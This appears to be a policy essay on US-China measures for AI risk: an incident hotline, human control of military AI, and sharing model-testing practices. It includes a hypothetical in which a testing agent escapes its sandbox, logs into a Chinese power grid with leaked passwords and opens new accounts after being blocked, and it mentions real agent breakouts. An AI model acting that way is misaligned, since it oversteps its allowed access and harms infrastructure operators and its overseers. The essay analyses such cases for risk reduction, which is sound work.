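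In the spring of 2026, an AI model produced a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The American military had launched aircraft with armed personnel to intercept the ship before someone caught the error, according to a CNN report that Kahn describes. Nobody had lost control of the model and it had not yet caused harm, so only the third and fourth definitions would clearly cover the event. Under the fourth, Washington would have had to tell Beijing, while the aircraft were in the air, that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a software error, which an official would understandably hesitate to do.

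The two governments would still need a threshold for which intrusions are serious enough to report. They could set it by listing the systems that matter, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and military communications. A duty officer can check a list much faster than she can decide whether an event is "serious". According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed protections for a similar list of energy, finance and healthcare.

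### An agent in a foreign power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weak points in software. The agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a power company in eastern China. Suppose also that the two governments have a channel for reporting AI incidents, with staff on duty at both ends.

- **Minute 0:** The agent logs in to the Chinese network through a rented server in Singapore, with a password it found online.
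- **Minute 8:** Security staff at the power company notice the login. They can't tell whether a spy, a criminal or a program is behind it.
- **Minute 15:** They block the account. The agent opens another, because it still needs access to finish its task. To the staff, this looks like a determined human attacker.
- **Minute 25:** An engineer at the American company sees unexpected traffic and stops the agent. She doesn't yet know whose network it was in, or whether a copy is still running.
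- **Minute 45:** The company traces the traffic to the Chinese power company. Its lawyers discuss whether to tell the government.
- **Minute 60:** The power company reports the intrusion to the Chinese authorities. The intruder has gone quiet, which is no comfort, since an attacker who had left a way back in would do the same.
- **Minute 75:** The American company calls its government.
- **Minute 90:** The American duty officer sends a warning.
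- **Minute 93:** The Chinese duty officer confirms that it has arrived and passes it to technicians.
- **Minute 120:** The technicians find the accounts and times from the warning in the power company's logs.
- **Minute 240:** A second American message reports that the company has searched its systems and found no copy of the agent.

From minute 60 to minute 90, Chinese officials know about the intrusion but have no explanation for it. They might disconnect part of the grid as a precaution or start preparing to retaliate. The risk would be higher if the network also served the military. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, warns that an attack on military communications tied to nuclear forces could lead to nuclear escalation. She notes that the American nuclear policy published in 2022 leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very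 severe consequences.

The company called its government 50 minutes after its engineer stopped the agent, and the government sent the warning 15 minutes later. A faster connection between the capitals could save only part of those 15 minutes.

Real companies have been much slower. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. The companies may have told the government before they told the public. But in November 2026 Trump's AI task force was still discussing standards for reporting safety incidents, and the administration had not announced any federal duty to report.

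Al-Sayed therefore calls a channel modelled on the nuclear lines pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That is too strong, because a government can still pass on what it learns late and answer worried questions from the other side. But she is right that the delay comes before the government learns of an incident. Governments own their nuclear weapons and know when one has gone missing, but they depend on companies to tell them about a missing AI agent.

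The delay could be just as long if a Chinese company's agent entered an American water utility's network. China's one-hour rule covers infrastructure operators that suffer an incident, not foreign companies whose networks a Chinese agent enters. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (published in Khaleej Times). They may therefore be no quicker than American laboratories to tell their government.

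### What makes a warning believable

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" but asked how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times. This is difficult because accidental intrusions and spying leave similar traces, and a government that was spying will also say the intrusion was an accident.

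The United States and China have had to communicate after a serious incident before. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said its targeting staff had used an outdated map, but Beijing did not accept that explanation. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton by telephone until a week after the bombing.

A warning is easier to believe if the receiver can check it and if it costs the sender something. In the power grid case, the first message should give:

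1. when the agent entered the network, and through which server and accounts;
2. which company ran the agent, and a statement that no government body ordered the intrusion;
3. when the company stopped the agent, so that the receiver can check that the traffic ended then;
4. what the sender doesn't know, such as whether a copy is still running;
5. who will answer technical questions, and when the next message will come.

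When the Chinese technicians find the accounts in their logs, they learn only that Washington knows about the intrusion, as it also would if it had attacked deliberately. Washington's disclosure of every route into the network that it knows of points to an accident, because it can no longer use those routes. A government that had planned the intrusion would be reluctant to give them up.

If Washington is being honest, saying that its list might be incomplete protects it. Without that admission, the whole warning will look like a cover story if the technicians later find a third account it did not mention.

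A small incident in October 2026 shows why such details are needed to check an explanation. Researchers reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, Khaleej Times reported. This explanation may well be true, but if the incident had involved an American power company, the US government could not have checked it from that statement alone.

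The receiver has duties too, if the channel is to last. It should at least confirm at once that the message has arrived, which doesn't commit it to believing the contents. It could also promise to keep the details secret, preserve its logs for a later review and wait a fixed time before retaliating while its technicians check. It would still be free to remove the agent from its network. The sender should promise to do what it can to stop the system. The 1971 agreement similarly required the country whose nuclear weapon was involved to make every effort to make it harmless.

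### Earlier lines between rivals

Before 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegram. Ruhl relates that Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. After the Cuban missile crisis, the US and Soviet governments installed a direct line between their leaders. It carried written text, which gave each side time to translate and think.

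The United States used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier towards a war zone where the Soviet Union backed Israel's opponents. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships following the American fleet could watch what the aircraft did. A good AI warning would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side has settled on its own explanation, and in terms that it can check.

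The 1971 accidents agreement added rules on when to use the line. They covered nuclear accidents, unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, signs of interference with those systems, and planned missile launches towards the other country. Because the agreement required a message in these cases, officers did not have to decide whether sending one would look weak.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year. The centres work around the clock and send short messages every day, mostly notifications that arms control agreements require. The messages follow a fixed format so that staff can translate and understand them quickly. On 11 September 2001 Washington used this routine channel for an unusual message, assuring the Kremlin that its defensive measures were not aimed at Russia, according to the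 European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

In 2013 the centres also began handling cyber incidents, which makes them the closest precedent for an AI channel. The best-known message about a cyber incident was an accusation. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. An AI channel will probably carry accusations too, because a government often notices an intrusion into its networks before the other government learns that one of its own companies caused the intrusion.

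The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The defence hotline reportedly helped in late 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call him before any attack.

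On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined the call, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The connection worked, but China was unwilling to use it. Wei would have had to listen to complaints about the balloon or respond to an American action that Beijing had just condemned.

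China is more willing to send notices than this record suggests. It has an agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China also told the United States and other countries in advance about missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although no agreement with Washington required it. Officials can clear the text of such a notice beforehand, and no senior official has to answer questions live.

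The lines that governments used most carried written messages, with agreed rules for when to send one. The centres also had routine traffic, so staff knew the procedure and silence was a sign that something was wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that also promotes CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis. For AI, habit matters more than a hardened connection, since the call in 2023 did not fail for technical reasons.

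This evidence is limited because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages are secret, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline to see what difference it made. Washington and Moscow also had more reason to use their line, because they had come close to nuclear war in 1962. The features may have encouraged use, or two governments that already wanted to talk may have built better lines.

Still, the record supports a channel in which duty officers exchange written notices, rather than one that relies on calls between senior officials. Such a channel would need a Chinese counterpart to the American risk reduction centre. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China could create one for nuclear notices and crisis messages. Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which might provide an occasion to create such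 a centre.

Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents, because exchanges between automated cyber systems could escalate before people can step in. That is plausible, but a phone call would also be too slow to stop such an exchange. A military hotline would be more useful for incidents that unfold over minutes or hours, such as Ruhl's example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Since most AI agents belong to companies, a civilian office would have to receive the other warnings, and the two governments have no matching pair of agencies.

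### Objections to the channel

Some officials will object that a warning reveals weaknesses. A rival would learn that a company lost control of its agent, that the agent could get through a particular defence, and how long the company took to notice. Keeping the message short limits what the rival learns. In the power grid case, nearly everything Washington would disclose is already in the Chinese logs, and the warning doesn't need to explain how the model works. The receiver should not have to reveal whether it had noticed the intrusion, since that would show how good its monitoring is.

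The channel may at first burden mainly the United States, which would probably send more warnings than it received because most of the alarming incidents so far have involved American laboratories. Critics in Congress could call this giving away intelligence. But the country whose AI agents break out more often also has more to lose from a misunderstanding, and evidence of worrying behaviour by Chinese models is growing.

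A warning can also be false. A government preparing a real attack could announce an "accident" to delay the response. Checking the details makes this harder, and a government caught lying would lose the use of the channel, but one that expects to be at war soon may not mind. The receiver should therefore wait before retaliating but keep defending its network. Honest mistakes are likely to be more common than lies, so a government should be able to withdraw a warning without embarrassment if an intrusion reported by a company turns out to be something else.

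The risk with the most historical support is that nobody answers. Written notices reduce this risk because a message can arrive even when the other government refuses to talk. Regular test messages would show whether someone is still on duty at the other end. Neither measure helps if Beijing or Washington decides to close the channel during a dispute. Such measures are voluntary and can end easily. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, according to War on the Rocks.

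Kahn accepts that a hotline might stop an accident from turning into a war, but he questions whether it would help contain an AI system that is hacking banks and copying itself onto servers around the world. A warning would give the other country some time to protect its banks, but it would not shut the system down. The two governments could do a little more if the warning described how to recognise the copies, because each could then search for them on servers in its own territory. Their technicians would have to agree beforehand on what such a description contains, so the talks would have to move from promising a procedure to exchanging methods.

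## Human control over military decisions

In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed on human control of decisions about nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, they agreed in November 2026 on human control of major military action in general. This promise takes less setup than the incident channel, since it needs no duty officers or message formats, but it is harder to define. "Human control" could mean that a general approves every strike, or only that a general set rules beforehand and has not checked since, and neither government has explained which it meant.

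### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same commitment.

The two governments needed at least a year to reach the agreement. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in Lima, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Seoul. A reporter who understood the declaration to rule out AI in nuclear launches asked Sullivan what had changed in Beijing. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making.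 Talks between scholars may have played a part.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI appears only in the sentences around it. The American nuclear strategy of 2022 was already broader, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. A computer analysis that wrongly reported incoming missiles would fall under the American rule but arguably not under the Lima sentence. The presidents did not define control, arrange any checks or plan a meeting of specialists to work out the details.

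On other military uses of AI, they went no further than stressing the need to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and said "you need to start somewhere". When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

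### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

In his CNBC interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave three versions of the newer understanding, as The Straits Times quoted him:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI, the administration's term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

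The first version would cover even a program that chooses routes for supply trucks. The other two apply only to major actions, and the last one only to the start of an operation. Under that version, a commander could order an attack and let machines choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "control" in the Lima sentence, because an officer who only watches a screen is involved.

Bessent was speaking on television, no written statement confirms what he said, and his department has no authority over the armed forces. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar noted in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

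In the Chinese readout, Xi calls for human control of AI in general, which covers chatbots and trading programs as well as missiles. He had said much the same at the White House in September, so his statement in Shenzhen does not appear to record a new military agreement. Xi may well have accepted Bessent's version in private, since it fits what Chinese diplomats have argued for years. But if the two governments later disagree about what he accepted, Washington has no Chinese text to cite.

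### Three meanings of human control

A person can control a weapon that uses AI in at least three ways:

1. **Approval.** A person approves each action before the machine takes it. Soldiers call this having a human "in the loop".
2. **Interruption.** The machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is a human "on the loop".
3. **Advance rules.** A person decides beforehand where, when and against what the machine may act, then leaves it to carry on.

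The table shows which kinds of control are possible in four hard cases.

| Case | Approval | Interruption | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ranks targets for a commander | Yes, but hollow if the commander is rushed | Yes, until the strike | Yes, if the commander chose the criteria |
| Automatic missile defence | No, in automatic mode | Barely, with seconds to act | Yes |
| A swarm of drones out of radio contact | No | No | Yes |
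| Early-warning analysis before a nuclear decision | Yes for the launch, no for the analysis | Yes, if someone doubts the alarm in time | Hardly, since nobody can foresee every false alarm |

**Target ranking.** Suppose a program proposes 90 targets an hour and a commander must approve each one, which gives her 40 seconds per target. She can reject a target that looks wrong, but she has no time to find out why the program chose a building or what it overlooked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the two governments accepted this, they would have to ask how the commander controls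 the target ranking as well as the strike.

**Missile defence.** A ship's crew facing several missiles at once may have only seconds, so nobody can approve each shot. A rule that required approval would leave the crew defenceless, and the US and Chinese navies would both insist on an exception. But defensive systems also make fatal mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The crews had the power to interrupt the system, but a Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

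An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone swarm and its operators. The swarm then has only the rules it was given in advance, which may be out of date. For example, a commander might allow it to attack any warship in a certain area, and an hour later the two governments might agree on a ceasefire. If human control has to include the ability to interrupt an attack, the swarm must stop attacking whenever it loses contact, which means that anyone with a good jammer can defeat it. Neither military is likely to accept that, so a definition of human control would matter more here than in the other cases.

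**Early warning.** On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more. If an AI system reported an attack with 97% confidence and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, consistent with the Lima statement. But the president would have little to go on except the system's analysis. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. If so, Chinese leaders could face the same time pressure as American ones.

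### American policy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09 of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The first version, from 2012, already defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select its own targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The directive doesn't ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The current version, from January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision was meant to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. Senior officials must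 review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but the department can waive the review in urgent cases. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt from the review.

In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. No published update is known. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires that national security AI systems be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor the system and "take corrective action as needed". This lets people control a system by interrupting it, but only if someone is monitoring it.

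The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

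Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning for more autonomy. In April 2026 it revised its manual for choosing targets. The new version says that humans currently initiate actions but that the military will move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The manual adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The department decides which decisions are "critical", so the word leaves it as much room as Bessent's "major" does.

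Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

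Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The memo she obtained is dated 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. None of this breaks the understanding as Bessent described it, because a command that operates thousands of autonomous drones could comply as long as a person launches each major operation.

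The US government now says less publicly about human control over nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework, alongside a presidential memorandum known as NSM-25, that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. Trump's June order rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The public text of the order doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex, which might. Part of the earlier position remains in a December 2024 law, which states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

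### Chinese policy

China set out its most detailed public position on autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva. The paper uses China's narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon, which covers only weapons that are indiscriminate, able to learn and impossible to stop. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend them at any time.

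Many weapons fall between the acceptable and unacceptable categories. For example, a swarm that has lost contact isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it isn't unacceptable either if it attacks only warships and does not learn as it goes. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still keep such swarms.

In an earlier position paper, from December 2021, China called on all countries to keep weapon systems under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. These papers are diplomatic texts. China is not known to have published an internal rule like the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell who in the People's Liberation Army reviews an autonomous weapon, or whether anyone can waive the review. Liao said that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. American commanders also want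 faster decisions for this reason.

China has published even less on nuclear command. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The Lima sentence is its clearest public commitment on AI in nuclear decisions, and China has no known published rule on AI in early warning.

The two countries' published texts are most similar on people's ability to interrupt a system. The American order requires that someone be able to correct the system, and the Chinese paper requires that someone be able to suspend it. Officials looking for a first shared definition could start there before debating swarms.

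### Why the promise is easy to make and hard to check

Each government can agree to human control without changing anything. Neither is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear war, and each can interpret a phrase as broad as "humans involved" to fit its existing policy. Refusing would be much more awkward, because a government would have to explain publicly why it wanted machines to decide.

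Checking is difficult because whether a human controls a weapon may depend on its software or on the orders given to its operators. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but not the software that picks a drone's target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Inspecting such a weapon would show what it can do, but not how its owner would use it in a war.

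Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's code, but neither military would agree, because the code might also show them how to defeat the weapon. Even if one did agree, it could install different software after the inspectors left. The weapon's behaviour in battle is not conclusive either. A drone that keeps attacking while an enemy jams its radio may be choosing its own targets or following one that an operator picked earlier. An observer in the command post of the commander with 40 seconds per target would see her approve each strike, but not whether she had understood it.

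The United States and China have made an unverifiable military promise before. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither country could confirm where the other's missiles were aimed, and crews could have retargeted them within minutes.

### What technical talks could add

Shared definitions would help most. Even close allies use different terms. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the United States requires "appropriate" human judgment, while Britain's Defence Ministry speaks of "meaningful human control" and NATO of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Allies can live with the differences because they do not expect to fight each other. For Washington and Beijing, a useful first step would be to replace "major" with a list, for instance:

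- attacks on the other country's territory;
- attacks on its crewed ships and aircraft;
- attacks on satellites and communications that its nuclear forces depend on.

They could then agree that a named commander must approve any such attack beforehand. A ship's automatic defences could still shoot down missiles. The rule would require approval where a mistake is most likely to start a war, and the two militaries could still disagree about smaller actions.

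Officials could also describe their approval procedures to each other without revealing any code. They could outline which ranks may authorise an autonomous attack, what information an officer must see first, and who can cancel the order. Washington could begin with its directive, which is already public. Beijing would have to disclose more new information and might refuse for that reason. Both would have to be careful about disclosing what a weapon does when it loses contact, since an enemy who knows that a drone turns back when jammed will jam it.

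On early warning, talks could usefully focus on what must happen before an alarm reaches the president. Each side could state that a second, independent sensor must confirm a warning from an AI system, and that trained staff must be able to reject it. The other side could not check this, but specialists could judge whether the procedure made sense, which they cannot do with the Lima statement on human control.

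Rules for exercises are the easiest to check, because each navy can watch the other at sea. The two militaries could announce large exercises with uncrewed vessels or aircraft in advance, and keep armed drones a fixed distance from the other side's crews. In 2014 their defence ministries signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on behaviour during encounters at sea and in the air. They could extend both to uncrewed systems. A ship's radar would show whether a drone had come too close, but not whether a person was controlling it. Compliance would therefore be little evidence of human control in wartime, though it would make peacetime accidents less likely.

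Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. Scholars from the two countries have worked through scenarios for years, and the officers who would make the decisions could do the same. They would probably soon learn whether the two sides mean the same thing by "control".

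### Is an uncheckable pledge worth having?

Supporters can argue that a pledge can influence a government from within even when nobody outside can check it. An officer who objects to an automated launch system can point to what her president promised. The pledge also gives diplomats standing to ask how the other side keeps it, and a government that breaks its word risks exposure by a defector or a leak. The 1998 promise had a modest practical benefit too, since a missile aimed at the open ocean will do less damage if launched by accident.

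The case against such a pledge is that governments have secretly broken similar ones. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A government that believes a false promise may neglect its defences. With AI, a misunderstanding is at least as likely as a lie. If a Chinese drone swarm sank an American ship after losing contact with its operators, Beijing could say that a human had set the swarm's rules, while Washington could say that no human had been involved. Each would think the other had broken its word, so the pledge would make the crisis worse.

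A pledge can also mislead the public. The Pentagon's targeting manual anticipates weapons that choose their own targets, but people who hear that humans will "always" be involved could reasonably conclude that neither country is building such weapons.

The nuclear statement is fairly strong, because it concerns one rare decision that both governments want to leave to humans, and both published it. It would be more useful if it also covered the warnings a president relies on. The Shenzhen understanding is much weaker, because it concerns weapons that both militaries want, and the public knows of it only from an American official who described it in three different ways. Trump and Xi could strengthen it without inspections by publishing one sentence, in both languages, that defines a major military action and requires a person to approve any such action.

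## Testing models before release: what rivals can share safely

The United States and China could tell each other how they design, run and score tests of AI models without revealing much sensitive information. The sensitive parts are mostly the dangerous questions and answers, and the methods testers use to get a model to perform at its best. Safety institutes in allied countries also omit much of this material from their publications.

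At a dinner in New York in November, Bessent announced the plan to exchange "best practices" for testing models. In *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng translated the phrase as *guifan*, which can also mean rules that companies must follow. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. In ifeng's account, he offered more cooperation on trade, technology and culture but did not address testing.

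Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so he turned next to testing models before release. He added that an idea now built into American policy was an obstacle.

### The parts of a test

A pre-release test has five parts:

1. **A threat.** Testers decide what worries them, for instance that a criminal with little skill could use the model to break into a company's network.
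2. **Tasks.** They write tasks that stand in for the threat and that they can score.
3. **Elicitation.** They try to draw out the model's full ability with good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. They may also switch off safeguards that would make it refuse.
4. **A threshold.** They say what result would be too dangerous, ideally before they run the test.
5. **A decision.** Someone releases the model, adds protections, limits who can use it or holds it back.

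The British and American institutes went through the first three parts in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

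One task was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged step 28.5. The network had no defenders, so this is evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems by itself, but not that it could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

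The institutes set no threshold. One complete attack in ten attempts may be too many for a model that anyone will be able to download, but there is no agreed answer. Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the model.

Companies sometimes set thresholds for themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, although it had not shown that the model would. A threshold therefore also needs a rule for what to do when results are uncertain.

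Elicitation is easy to overlook, but it can change a test result considerably. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used the Chinese developer's recommended instructions for mathematics problems. Without them, the model scored 5–10% lower. If testers elicit a dangerous ability poorly, they may pass a model from which a patient criminal will later get much better results.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

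Bucknall and colleagues asked in 2025 what could go wrong if rivals worked together on technical AI safety. They identified four risks:

- **Advancing AI in general.** Safety research may make everyone's models more capable, including at dangerous tasks.
- **Helping the rival in particular.** The country in the lead may lose some of its advantage.
- **Exposing secrets.** Testing whether a model could attack a power grid, for example, may require detailed knowledge of the grid.
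- **Openings for harm.** A partner may hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then assessed four kinds of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems and chips | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the claims concern things both sides already know | Possible, for example during inspections of data centres | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
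| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable if they leave out sensitive subjects | Little direct risk, though a country may steer standards in its favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, but probably a small effect | Less likely, since both sides have access | Possible if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or backdoors |
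| Evaluations: tests of what models can and will do | Unlikely, except indirectly | Yes, if testers share elicitation methods | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Little from shared questions, more from joint tests |

They concluded that verification and protocols are easier subjects for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

**Verification** is relatively safe for rivals to share because it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. For example, checking a company's statement that it trained its model on a certain dataset reveals much less than finding out what data it used.

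To support its claim that it tested the same version of an open-weight model that the company released, a Chinese institute can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Anyone who downloads the model can calculate the code again, and if someone has altered the file, the codes will differ. The check reveals nothing about how to build a better model. It would be harder with a closed model, because outsiders never get the file.

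Other kinds of verification are riskier. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects it. A country that helps design the checking system could build in a weakness that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws. But verification is probably less safe in practice than they rank it, and both governments would rather exchange test questions about false news than admit each other's inspectors.

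**Protocols** are safe to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The two governments could agree, for example, that every test report must state whether the model's safeguards were on. That rule would give neither side new knowledge, but it would let each understand the other's results. But negotiators can spoil a protocol by bargaining over its scientific content, a danger that Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge.

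**Evaluations** are harder to share safely for three reasons. First, some elicitation methods also improve the product. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and developers then built the instruction into some of their systems. Second, a developer who wants a dangerous ability can use a test for it to measure progress. Third, a joint test may require giving foreign specialists access to an unreleased model.

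But the paper also lists low-risk evaluations, such as tests for false or biased content and research on why scores are unreliable. Since some parts of testing are safe to share and others are not, officials would do better to go through a test part by part than to accept or reject the whole subject. The paper does not cover how useful each kind of cooperation would be, so the safest subject could turn out to matter little.

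### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese officials want to compare how they test whether a model would help someone with a biology degree but no weapons experience make a biological weapon.

One good design is an uplift study. Testers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same difficult but harmless laboratory problems. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use the model. Experts then grade the work without knowing who had the model. If the second group does much better, the model provides real help. Testers can also privately put dangerous questions directly to the model and have specialists grade its answers.

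The table sorts the parts of such a test by what the two governments could tell each other.

| Part | Openly | Only in summary | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | What kind of person and what kind of help the testers worry about | Why they chose this scenario | Intelligence about real groups, or which steps in making a weapon are hardest |
| Tasks | The study design and the harmless problems | How many dangerous questions there are and the broad fields they cover | The dangerous questions and their answers |
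| Elicitation | Time, tools, number of attempts, whether safeguards were on | How much difference the testers' methods made | The instructions that produced dangerous answers |
| Threshold | How the testers set it and who approved it | Whether a model crossed it | Any wording that shows which missing skill holds weapon makers back |
| Decision | Who decides and what the options are | Which kinds of protection the developer added | Details that would help someone get round the protections |

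The test questions are dangerous even without the answers, because they show what experts think a weapon maker most needs to know. Sharing a list of them would make it more likely to leak, and would show each government what the other's defence scientists have studied. These risks apply even though China and the United States both have excellent biologists, who may learn no new biology from each other's lists.

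Summaries carry a smaller risk. If testers announce that one open-weight model is the best at biology, a terrorist learns which one to download. CAISI took a limited form of this risk when it reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

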